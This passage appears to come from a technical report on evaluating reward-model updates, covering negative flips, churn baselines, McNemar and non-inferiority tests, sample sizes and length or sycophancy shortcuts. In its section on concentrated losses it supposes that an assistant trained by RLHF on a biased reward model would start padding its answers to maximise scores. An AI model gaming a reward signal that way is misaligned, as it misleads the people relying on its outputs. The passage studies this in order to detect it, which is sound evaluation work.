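| Negative flip rate, Yan and colleagues | 915 comparisons | 6.6% |
| Negative flip rate, Sheng and Lu | 677 the supervisor got right | 8.9% |
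| Negative flip impact | 222 student errors | 27.0% |
| Relative negative flip rate | 164 expected if independent | 36.5% |

### What the published accuracies allow

Write A for the reference model's accuracy and B for the new model's, both as fractions. Then

smallest possible negative flip rate = max(0, A − B)

largest possible negative flip rate = min(A, 1 − B).

The first holds because a net loss needs at least that many negative flips. The second holds because every negative flip is a comparison that the old model got right and the new model got wrong, so there can't be more negative flips than either of these. For the four students, this gives the following counts per training run, on average:

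| Student | Net change in correct comparisons | Fewest negative flips | Most negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +16 | 0 | 222 |
| Confidence-based | −19 | 19 | 257 |
| SEAM | −143 | 143 | 381 |
| ANCHOR | +33 | 0 | 205 |

At the top of its range, the naive student would have corrected all 238 of the supervisor's errors and made 222 new ones. That is hard to believe for a model trained on the supervisor's labels, but the accuracies don't rule it out. The accuracies don't even show that ANCHOR had fewer negative flips than SEAM.

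Further arithmetic cannot narrow these ranges, so the evaluator has to save the outputs for each comparison. Ideally, these include both answers' scores for every model and training run, saved together with the label. Scores take up almost no space, and unlike a record of right and wrong, they show how close each decision was.

### Flips behind small changes and large gains

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of teaching a multimodal model, which answers questions about images, to decline the unanswerable ones. One method lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, because the 41 questions the model got newly right offset most of the 62 it got newly wrong.

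Zhang therefore limits the questions a model newly gets wrong to either zero or 0.5% of the total, regardless of how many it newly gets right. For a reward model, such a limit would be stricter than a tolerated loss of accuracy of the same size, which restricts only the net change.

Negative flips also occur in updates that clearly improve a model. Cai and colleagues studied software that turns requests to a virtual assistant into structured commands. Moving to a larger language model raised the share of exactly correct outputs from 85.67% to 86.97%. This net gain of 1.30 points came from 4.62% of outputs becoming correct and 3.32% becoming incorrect. About a quarter of the new model's errors were negative flips.

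Sheng and Lu examined six version updates of open language models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old model had solved (negative flips).

### Random churn and the retrained copy

Some of these flips may mean very little. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe produce models that disagree on some items. Also, if an item's label is wrong, a negative flip on that item is an improvement.

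Yan and colleagues measured how much disagreement comes from retraining alone. Two copies of an image classifier called ResNet-152, trained from different random starting weights, both had 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause about 5.2% negative flips. They also retrained a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, and compared the result with two real upgrades:

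| Replacement for ResNet-18 | Change in accuracy | Negative flip rate | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained ResNet-18 | −0.05 | 6.44% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50 | +4.39 | 4.89% | 27.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | +7.38 | 4.03% | 25.2% |

Both upgrades caused fewer negative flips than retraining the old model did. An evaluator who saw only the 4.89% might well have blamed the new architecture. The upgrades caused fewer flips partly because a more accurate model makes fewer errors of any kind. The relative rate adjusts for this and is still slightly lower for the upgrades.

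To answer the churn objection, the evaluator retrains the reference model on the same data with a different random seed and counts the negative flips between the original and the copy. Only flips beyond that baseline need another explanation. In Cai and colleagues' results for grammatical parsing, switching from one type of parser to another gained 1.95 points but made 3.84% of sentences newly wrong. Retraining each type with a new seed made nearly as many newly wrong, 3.67% and 3.44%.

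In the HelpSteer3 example, the baseline would have needed no extra training. Le and colleagues averaged their accuracies over three training runs, so saved outputs from the three weak supervisors would show how often they disagree. The copy would also flip on wrongly labelled comparisons, so the baseline partly accounts for label errors. Relabelling the flipped comparisons addresses those errors more directly.

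A copy retrained from scratch is too lenient a baseline for a reward model fine-tuned from an earlier working version. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) updated text classifiers with additional training data. They note that starting from the old model's weights causes fewer negative flips than starting again from the pretrained model. Yan and colleagues found with image classifiers that some flips still occur when training starts from the old weights. A fairer baseline would be the old reward model trained further on its old data, for as many steps as the new model was fine-tuned.

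One copy may also be unrepresentative. Schumann and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten random seeds, which takes little compute for small classifiers but a lot for large reward models. Two or three copies would at least show how much the baseline varies.

A developer who finds a lot of random churn can also reduce it if it matters. Yan and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose by only 0.18 percentage points.

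### Subtracting lucky guesses

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate chance flips without retraining anything. They assume that a model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or guesses evenly among k options. There are then k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so the share of questions that the model gets right by luck is (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1). A chance negative flip needs a lucky guess before the training and an error after it. If these are independent,

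chance negative flip rate = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy).

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed rate and treat any negative result as zero. A reward model chooses between two answers, so k − 1 is 1. For the naive student, the formula gives 0.2597 × 0.2426 = 6.3%, or 58 comparisons. Subtracting these from the 60 negative flips in the illustrative table would leave about 2.

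Their worked example has an arithmetic error. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and they put the corrected forgetting at "about 6%". The formula gives a chance rate of 0.20 / 3 × 0.30 = 2%, and subtracting that from 10% leaves 8%. The 10% is also only the minimum share of negative flips, since the same fall in accuracy allows up to 30%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for reward models. A reward model gives the same two answers the same scores every time, and where it can't judge their quality, its guess may depend on something like length. The supervisor and the student in the worked example are both Llama models, and the student was trained to match the supervisor's probabilities, so it probably learned many of the supervisor's guesses too. If it repeated all of them, there would be no chance flips, and subtracting 58 would hide real losses.

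The formula can also subtract too little, because comparisons that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. Under the know-or-guess assumption, the supervisor gets 48.1% of the comparisons right without guessing, and the student 51.5%. Suppose the student's 51.5% includes all of the supervisor's 48.1%, and both models guess independently on the remaining 48.5%. A quarter of those remaining comparisons would then be negative flips by chance alone. They would make up 12.1% of the test set, or 111 comparisons, which is nearly twice the correction.

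Saved outputs can be used to test the assumption that guesses are independent. If they were, the supervisor would be right at least half the time when the student guessed wrong, so at least 111 of the student's 222 errors should be negative flips, allowing for chance variation. A count of 60 would be strong evidence against independence.

The correction is misleading for SEAM. Subtracting 99 from at least 143 negative flips could leave as few as 44. But chance produces positive flips about as often as negative ones, so it can't explain a net loss of 143. The correction is best kept for cases where retraining a copy is impractical, and even then the uncorrected count should appear next to it.

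### Flips across the stages of training

Harmon and colleagues applied their corrected counts to nearly 30 combinations of language model and training stage, using 12 public benchmarks. They describe the results in broad terms:

| Training stage | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | low to moderate in most subjects | few |
| Instruction tuning | low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | moderate, mainly in maths |
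| Reasoning training from a base model | low to moderate, with the same peaks | many in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | few | few |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | varies by model | varies by model |

Larger models generally had fewer negative flips. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became a coding model, the flip counts showed moderate forgetting, but the ordinary difference in accuracy showed little.

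Some of the measured forgetting came from the format of the answers. Coding models sometimes put their answers inside program code, and other models replied with a number when the test required a letter. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model could have answered a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Neither problem arises with reward models, because the evaluator only compares two scores.

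The evidence for the peak in culture is weak because that category contained only two tasks, one about sport and one about film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly by similar trends in forgetting, which makes the differences between categories look clearer than they are. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the groups before counting any flips.

### Finding a concentrated loss

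Scattered negative flips are probably less harmful in a reward model than in a photo app, where users notice each new mistake. People never see a reward model's individual scores, and the assistant trains on very many of them. Flips concentrated in one kind of comparison are more dangerous, because RLHF will push the assistant towards the responses that the reward model wrongly scores higher.

Suppose the evaluator divides the illustrative HelpSteer3 results by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter of the two:

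| Preferred answer | Comparisons | Supervisor right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 550 | 440 | 15 | 60 | 485 |
| Shorter | 365 | 237 | 45 | 16 | 208 |
| All | 915 | 677 | 60 | 76 | 693 |

Accuracy rises from 80.0% to 88.2% where the better answer is longer and falls from 64.9% to 57.0% where it is shorter. This student now favors longer answers more strongly, and an assistant trained to maximize its scores would probably start padding its answers. The total of 60 negative flips does not show this, and correcting for guessing would have removed nearly all of them from the count.

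The positive flips are essential here because 45 negative and 45 positive flips in the second group would look like churn on difficult comparisons. The retrained copy's flips should be grouped the same way, since some groups may be less stable than others.

Evaluators can also group comparisons by topic. HelpSteer3 has general, science, programming and multilingual parts, and the general prompts can be sorted further by subject. Another option is to group questions by when the model learned to answer them. Zhang tracked 57 questions that the model had learned to answer correctly only in the previous training stage. The method that lost 62 correct answers overall lost 17 of these. The 57 questions made up about 1% of the test but more than a quarter of the losses, so the newest abilities were especially likely to be lost. Developers who update a reward model repeatedly could check for the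 same pattern.

Grouping the newly wrong comparisons by confidence helps separate churn from more serious losses. HelpSteer3's annotators graded how much better one answer was than the other, so a flip on a pair they found nearly equal is less worrying than one on a pair with a clear winner. The reference model's score difference is also useful. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that previously correct predictions with smaller margins are more likely to flip, because a slight shift in the decision boundary is enough to change them.

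Sheng and Lu tested how well the old model's confidence predicts negative flips. They calculated how often the old model was less confident in a randomly chosen flip than in a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, where 50% would mean no relationship. Across five of the updates, the figure was 74% to 84% on a broad multiple-choice test but 44% to 64% on HumanEval. Choosing between two answers is more like multiple choice than writing a program, so most of a reward model's churn should occur in comparisons where the reference model's two scores were close.

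A reviewer with limited time should start with the negative flips where the annotators strongly agreed and the reference model's scores were far apart, because random churn and bad labels are least likely to explain those. If these flips share a topic or a style of answer, the evaluator can check new comparisons of that kind for the same problem. With 20 groups of comparisons, one or two will probably look bad by luck, so a loss in any one group needs a significance test before anyone acts on it.

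## Telling a real loss from chance

A test set is a sample. HelpSteer3's 915 test comparisons stand in for all the comparisons of that kind that a reward model might have to judge, and a different 915 would have given every model a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from this idea and recommends giving a standard error with every score. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that an unlimited supply of comparisons would give. For an accuracy A measured on n comparisons,

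standard error = √(A(1 − A) / n).

For 75% accuracy on 915 comparisons, the standard error is 1.43 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or 2.8 points here. The accuracies of the naive student (75.74%) and its weak supervisor (74.03%) fall within each other's intervals. This doesn't settle whether the difference is due to chance, because both models judged the same comparisons.

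### Why pairing helps

If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 915 comparisons, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.43² + 1.43²) = 2.02 points. On a shared test set, some of the sampling error cancels out, because an unusually hard batch of comparisons lowers both accuracies and leaves the difference much the same.

Only flips contribute to the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that for two equally accurate models

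standard error of the difference = √(share of comparisons that flip / n).

The true share is unknown for the HelpSteer3 example, so the calculations below assume 15%, which gives a standard error of 1.28 points. A 15% share is equivalent to a correlation of 0.6 between the two models' right and wrong answers.

The 15% is a guess, but data from other models give a rough range. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it, tested on the same items. The median share of flips was 12.0%, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 6.4% to 22.5%. A 1-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student are probably less alike than a model and its compressed copy, so 15% could easily be too low. If the share were 22.5%, the standard error would be 1.57 points.

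### McNemar's test

The confidence-based student got about 19 fewer of the 915 HelpSteer3 comparisons right than its supervisor. If 15% of the comparisons flipped, there would be about 137 flips, with 78 negative (right to wrong) and 59 positive (wrong to right).

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether equally accurate models would often produce such an uneven split. It ignores the comparisons that didn't flip. Among those that did, equally accurate models should produce negative and positive flips with equal probability, like heads and tails. The test statistic is

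z = (negative flips − positive flips) / √(negative flips + positive flips) = 19 / √137 = 1.62.

For equally accurate models, z approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it would be 1.62 or higher 5.2% of the time. This one-sided p-value just misses the usual 5% threshold. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gains, gives 10.5%. The one-sided test suits an evaluator who decided beforehand to look only for losses.

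The test has several versions. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probability directly and gives 6.2%. The mid-p version subtracts half the probability of the observed split from that and gives 5.3%. Kübler and colleagues use the exact version because it guarantees that false alarms stay below the chosen rate. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. Across their 9,595 scenarios, with 10 to 100 pairs each, the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test averaged 2.0% for the exact version and 3.5% for the mid-p version, whose rate never exceeded 5%. The versions differ less when there are more flips, but an evaluator should still choose one in advance, because anyone with a p-value this close to the threshold could be tempted to pick the version that gives the result they want.

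The published accuracies are enough to show that the SEAM student's loss is real. It had at most 619 flips, and even with that many, its net loss of 143 comparisons gives a z of 5.7, far beyond what chance would produce. The confidence-based student could have had anywhere from 19 to 495 flips, so its z could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.4. Its loss would be significant at the one-sided 5% level with 133 flips but not with 135, and only the saved outputs could show how many there were.

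### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one. For a source gain, the steps are:

1. Give each comparison +1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise.
2. Draw 915 comparisons at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average their values to get one resampled source gain.
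4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and sort the results.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% confidence interval.

This resampling keeps the pairing because each value already contains both models' results. Resampling the two models separately would bring back the larger standard error. For the 78 negative and 59 positive flips above, the bootstrap interval runs from about −4.6 to +0.4 points, almost the same as the interval from the formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and recommends it only for complicated scores or sampling schemes.

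If a test set contains several pairs of answers to the same prompt, a student that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. The evaluator should then draw whole prompts in step 2 and include every comparison for each one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases.

Ignoring such groups can make results look much more precise than they are. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. If every prompt in a 915-comparison test had about four comparisons that always flipped together, the test would be equivalent to only 229 independent comparisons, and the standard error would double to 2.56 points. McNemar's test treats every flip as independent, so it has the same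 problem. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both paired and grouped results.

### The regression cost is too high on average

Because the regression cost ignores gains, chance biases it upwards, and the size of the bias follows from the normal distribution. Write s for the standard error of the source gain, and suppose the student is exactly as good as its reference model. The measured gain is then approximately s × Z, where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the time the gain is positive and the cost is zero. The other half of the time, the cost is the size of the apparent loss, which averages 0.80s. Over both halves,

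average regression cost = s × ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.40s,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. With s at 1.28 points, a student that has lost nothing has an average cost of 0.51 points, and its Net Transfer Score (NTS) is too low by the same amount.

The bias shrinks the further the student is from its reference, whether better or worse. A student that is truly 1 point better still averages a measured loss of 0.16, while one that is truly 2 points worse averages 2.03. The bias is larger on a smaller test set, so the same student would tend to get a lower NTS on a small source test than on a large one.

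Le and colleagues' mean regression costs are small enough for this bias to matter. If 15% of comparisons flipped on every source dataset, 12 students exactly as good as their supervisors, each trained once, would have a mean regression cost of about 0.4 points. The actual means were 0.33 for the naive method and 0.56 for the confidence-based one, though averaging over three training runs should reduce the bias somewhat. The individual settings are more informative. Most of the naive method's mean regression cost comes from the Qwen student's 3.06-point loss on HelpSteer3, which is 2.4 standard errors and harder to attribute to chance.

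Bootstrapping the regression cost doesn't remove the bias. When the student is equal to its reference, averaging the cost over the resamples raises it from 0.40s to 0.56s, because each resample adds random variation before gains are set to zero.

One remedy is to ignore losses smaller than 1.645 standard errors, or 2.11 points here. The evaluator can then either count larger losses in full or count only the part above the threshold. The other remedy is to report the source gain with its sign and confidence interval, without cutting anything off. The average charge under each rule would be:

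| Rule | No true change | True loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression cost | 0.51 | 2.03 |
| Full loss, if above the threshold | 0.13 | 1.44 |
| Only the part above the threshold | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Source gain with its sign reversed | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Both threshold rules reduce the bias by penalizing real losses too little, especially when the test set is small. A developer could lower the penalty by testing on fewer comparisons, which is a bad incentive. The first threshold rule also jumps, as a fixed limit on the loss does. A single comparison determines whether the penalty for the confidence-based student's loss is 2.12 points or zero. The signed source gain has neither problem, so it is the better default. Anyone who needs an NTS can report both.

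### Why "no significant loss" isn't enough

A non-significant result on McNemar's test can mean that the student has not got worse or that the test had too few comparisons to detect the loss. With 15% flips, a one-sided 5% test would detect a true 2-point loss 47% of the time with 915 comparisons and 19% of the time with 229. If a developer treated a non-significant result as a pass, a student that had got worse would therefore be more likely to pass when tested on less data.

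In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) warns biologists about the same mistake, because an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it. Singh's collection suggests that this often leaves the question open for compressed models. Of the 1,398 older cases, 69% showed no significant difference but had too little data to rule out a difference of 2 points or more. The share was 78% in the 309 newer cases, where compression did less damage.

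A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. It starts by assuming that the true loss is at least as large as the tolerated loss, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the evaluator accepts the model only if

source gain − 1.645 × standard error > −tolerated loss.

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit. If the true loss equals the tolerated loss, the model has about a 5% chance of being accepted. Medicine uses the same kind of test to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an established one. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of drug trials, states the same rule, that the confidence interval must lie beyond the margin.

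With a tolerated loss of 2 points, chosen only as an illustration, the four Llama students would have these results on HelpSteer3:

| Student | Source gain | Lower confidence limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.71 | −0.40 | yes |
| Confidence-based | −2.12 | −4.23 | no |
| SEAM | −15.67 | below −15.67 | no |
| ANCHOR | +3.57 | +1.46 | yes |

The limits are calculated as if each average accuracy came from one training run. The confidence-based student's loss was just short of significant in McNemar's test, but the student would be accepted here only if the tolerated loss were more than 4.23 points.

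The two tests can also disagree when a loss is statistically significant but small. On 25,000 comparisons, a loss of 0.5 points would be significant, but the lower limit would be −0.9, so a developer who tolerates a loss of 2 points could reasonably accept the model.

### How many comparisons the test needs

A good test should also accept most students that have lost nothing. The usual target is 80%, known as the test's power. For a student exactly as good as its reference, this requires the tolerated loss to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Rearranging gives

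comparisons needed = share that flip × (2.487 / tolerated loss)²,

with the tolerated loss as a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02. The table uses Singh's three percentages as well as the assumed 15%, and it rounds the last two columns up to the next ten.

| Share that flip | Smallest tolerated loss that 915 comparisons support | Needed for 2 points | Needed for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 2.1 points | 990 | 3,960 |
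| 12.0% | 2.8 points | 1,860 | 7,420 |
| 15.0% | 3.2 points | 2,320 | 9,280 |
| 22.5% | 3.9 points | 3,480 | 13,920 |

Under the 15% assumption, the HelpSteer3 test set is too small for a tolerated loss of 2 points, because an equally good student would fail the test 53% of the time. Enlarging the set to the required 2,320 comparisons would mean moving about 1,400 of the 17,708 training comparisons into it, which seems acceptable. Halving the tolerated loss to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 9,280, which would take almost half of the training comparisons.

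New comparisons could cost less if annotators label only the pairs on which the original and fine-tuned reward models disagree. If both models prefer the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the pair adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. A developer could score 1,400 new pairs with both models, which requires no labels, and then pay annotators to judge only the 210 or so on which the models disagree, without showing the annotators which model preferred which answer. The other pairs still count towards n.

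The number of comparisons needed also depends on how good the student really is. If the tolerated loss is 2 points, a student that has truly lost 0.5 points is closer to the limit and would need over 4,100 comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing. One that is truly 1 point better would need only about 1,030 for the same chance.

Singh uses the same formula for a stricter claim, that two models differ by less than the margin in either direction. The formula overstates the power for this claim because the student must pass a test in each direction. When there is no true difference, the power is about 60% instead of the intended 80%. The formula is correct when testing only for losses.

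Some evaluators use a 2.5% error rate instead of 5%, which raises the number of comparisons needed for a 2-point margin to about 2,950. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses this stricter rate with a 2-point margin, which it justifies as the smallest difference that 2,000 items could show. This accurately reflects the test's limits, but it lets the size of the test set determine how much loss is acceptable. A developer should first decide how much loss is harmless and then find enough comparisons to test for it.

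*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows how a small test can be inconclusive. With 542 programming tasks and a margin of 3 points, compressed models of two sizes both had an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Narrowly missing the 5% threshold is weak evidence of a problem, but it is still not evidence that the loss was under 3 points.

### Variation between training runs

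The standard errors so far account only for the variation from which comparisons are in the test set. They treat the trained models as fixed, which is right for a developer deciding whether to use one particular reward model. They are not enough to judge whether a training method tends to cause losses, because another random seed would produce a different student.

Training more students helps average out the variation between runs but doesn't make the test set any larger. Three students tested on the same 915 comparisons don't provide 2,745 independent results. If those comparisons happen to suit the student's training method, all three will look too good. To combine runs, an evaluator can average each comparison's results over the students, do the same for the supervisors, and bootstrap the differences by prompt. The resulting interval still describes only those runs, so the evaluator should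 also report the gain from each one.

Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing language models that use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Drawing a different sample reversed which method was more accurate in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. Reward-model training involves many more random choices, so a ranking based on one run of each method deserves little trust when the gap is small.

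A few runs also give only a rough idea of how much the results vary. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the measured value. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) used five runs per model and reported the differences between models without a significance test, on the grounds that five runs were too few for a meaningful one.

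Le and colleagues report a standard deviation over three seeds for each of their 216 accuracies. Of these standard deviations, 86 are either 0.72 or 0.77, and none is above 0.77. The preprint doesn't explain the repetition, so these values deserve little weight. The results from each run would be more useful.

### Many tests and repeated choices

An evaluator who tests 20 domains at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold.

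*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which tested classifiers on 546 cases, shows that the choice of analysis can decide whether a difference counts as significant. Google's Gemini beat xAI's Grok by 2.0 points, and the uncorrected bootstrap interval, 0.4 to 3.9, excluded zero. But McNemar's test, with Holm's correction for four comparisons, found no significant difference.

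A non-inferiority test on several domains doesn't need this correction if the model has to pass on all of them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses this rule, called an intersection-union test. A model with an unacceptable loss in even one domain can be accepted only if it passes that domain's test by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5%. But with five independent domains and 80% power in each, a model that had lost nothing would pass all five only 33% of the time. For a tolerated loss of 2 points, raising this to 80% would take about 4,220 comparisons per domain instead of 2,320.

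A single test on all domains combined needs less data but can miss a loss in one domain. Kübler and colleagues used six benchmarks to test a Llama model whose weights had been compressed to 8 bits. McNemar's test on the pooled results gave a p-value of 0.21, while a test based on the benchmark with the clearest decline gave 0.014, after correcting for the selection of that benchmark from the six. The source domain should therefore always have its own test.

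Keeping whichever checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) has the best test accuracy causes a similar problem. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.28 points, the best would look about 2 points better than it was, which is enough to hide a loss of that size. Checkpoints from one run usually make many of the same errors, so the real bias is probably smaller. Choosing the reference model this way would have the opposite effect, and could make a new model appear to have got worse when it hadn't.

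Le and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by using the final checkpoint after three passes through the training data. Developers who choose a checkpoint on validation data should still run the source test only once. If they fail the test and try again with another student or checkpoint, the 5% error rate no longer holds. They then need to either correct for the number of attempts or use new test comparisons.

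## Finding out what a lower source score means in use

The main objection to any score that penalises source losses, including the Net Transfer Score (NTS), is that a reward model with a source-domain regression may still judge answers better than its reference model. Part of the reference model's accuracy may come from a shortcut, a feature such as length that often accompanies the preferred answer without making it better. The reference model may also have learned to repeat mistakes in the labels. Correcting either fault would improve a model's judgement but lower its source score.

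*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an experiment with a planted shortcut. In the training data, taken from Anthropic's preference comparisons, 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones began with the same sycophantic phrase. A reward model that looked only for the phrase, and guessed when both answers or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time on test data with the same pattern. A second model that ignored the phrase and got 75% by judging the answers themselves would seem to have a source loss of 5 points. In the experiment's test data, the phrase is equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the first model would drop to 50% and the second would stay at 75%.

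### Shortcuts in reward models and their tests

Natural shortcuts are harder to spot. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like expressions as typical ones.

Test sets also contain shortcuts, meaning surface features that predict a label. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that searches for these features and applies it to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six categories. In the safety category, an apologetic refusal predicted the label correctly every time it appeared. A reward model that stopped favouring apologies for their own sake could therefore lose points there. The search covered only the benchmark's texts, though, so it doesn't show that any reward model relies on these features.

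Clymer and colleagues looked for such reliance in 2023, in their GENIES experiments with reward models made from LLaMA-30B. On ordinary changes of subject, the models did well. One trained on Python programming scored 84% on US history questions (90% according to an appendix). The results were much worse on tests designed to expose shortcuts, such as instructions that mention a $100 payment for disobeying them:

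| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy after direct training for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | payment or other reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 91.9 |
| Programming | instruction asks for a wrong answer | 42.4 | 95.2 |
| Programming | common misconceptions | 58.8 | 93.9 |
| Pattern puzzles | trick questions that people often get wrong | 13.2 | 100.0 |
| Pattern puzzles | sycophancy | 94.4 | 96.8 |

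The last column shows that the underlying model could do all of these tasks, but the training data didn't separate following an instruction from the other traits good answers usually share.

On the source datasets for the ordinary tests, choosing the answer to which the untrained language model assigned a higher probability was right 78% of the time, so a reward model could reach 78% source accuracy without any learned judgement. Clymer and colleagues couldn't confirm that the trained reward models used this rule. The rule's accuracy on a source dataset was only weakly related to how many target errors the rule shared with the reward model.

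The clearest shortcut was length. A reward model trained only on comparisons where the shorter answer was preferred did badly on comparisons where the longer answer was preferred. It still did badly when the longer answer was preferred in 10% of its training examples.

GENIES shows that a good source score can be misleading, but not that any particular drop in source score was an improvement. In its experiments, Mass Mean Shift transferred better than LoRA fine-tuning but had lower "in-distribution" accuracy (86%, compared with 94%). Those figures are averages over the target datasets, for models trained and tested on the same target. They don't measure source accuracy, so they aren't direct evidence that a drop in source score can accompany better judgement.

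### Why a fall still needs an explanation

Anyone can blame shortcuts for a disappointing source score, so that explanation deserves weight only if it correctly predicts which comparisons the new model gets wrong. Until then, it is safer to assume that the model has got worse.

Losing a shortcut can also make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, failures more than doubled. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting for length alone can push a reward model towards other cues, most likely flattery and confident wording.

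A fall can have four main causes, and more than one may apply. The table gives the results to expect from three tests.

| Cause | Source gain after balancing for length | Annotators who can't see the labels | Strong ceiling on the negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss of judgement | still negative | agree with the labels | mostly right |
| Lost length shortcut | near zero or positive | mostly agree with the labels | often right, if it learned the shortcut |
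| Label errors | still negative | often agree with the new model | often disagrees with the labels |
| Conflicting annotation rules | still negative | depends on the guidelines they follow | mostly right |

If the score fell because the new model lost a shortcut, annotators may, surprisingly, find that the labels are correct on the comparisons it now gets wrong. The old model got those comparisons right only by using the shortcut. The new model improves on other comparisons, where the shortcut misled the old one.

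### Balancing for length

The simplest test is to keep only the source comparisons in which the two answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%, and recalculate the source gain. This needs no new labels or training, but it may leave few comparisons. If a fifth of HelpSteer3's 915 test comparisons qualified and 15% of those flipped between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain would be 2.9 points.

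The evaluator can instead keep nearly all the comparisons by calculating one source gain for those where the preferred answer is longer and another for those where it is shorter, then averaging the two. In the earlier made-up flip counts for the naive student, the gains were +8.2 and −7.9 points, so the balanced gain is 0.1 points instead of 1.7.

Le and colleagues report how often the preferred answer is longer in each of their datasets. The last column below gives the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer, or the shorter one where that works better, excluding pairs of equal length.

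| Dataset | Preferred answer is longer | Accuracy from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 59% | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | 56% | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43% | 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 62% |
| RAIL | 34% | 66% |

Always choosing the longer answer on HelpSteer3 would be right 56% of the time, 6 points better than guessing, and length should add less to the accuracy of a model that also uses other evidence. Losing a general preference for longer answers therefore can't explain the SEAM student's loss of 15.67 points. It could explain the confidence-based student's loss of 2.12 points, but only if the preference changed a lot. If the student lost b points of accuracy where the preferred answer is longer and gained b points where it is shorter, its overall loss would be (0.56 − 0.44) × b, so b would have to be about 18. A change that large would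 be easy to see in the saved outputs.

Length could matter more on RAIL, where it is worth 16 points. SEAM lost 5.14 points there with Llama and 10.28 with Qwen, so losing a preference for shorter answers might explain the drops. These calculations assume the same length preference for all prompts. Length could be more informative if, for example, annotators liked long essays but short code, so a careful evaluator would also balance length within each type of prompt.

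The percentages also show that a student that learned from HelpSteer3 to prefer longer answers would benefit on Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback, so a target gain on either doesn't rule out this shortcut. On RAIL, always choosing the longer answer would be right only 34% of the time. Testing a helpfulness student there would show whether it has this preference, but would also change the standard for a good answer.

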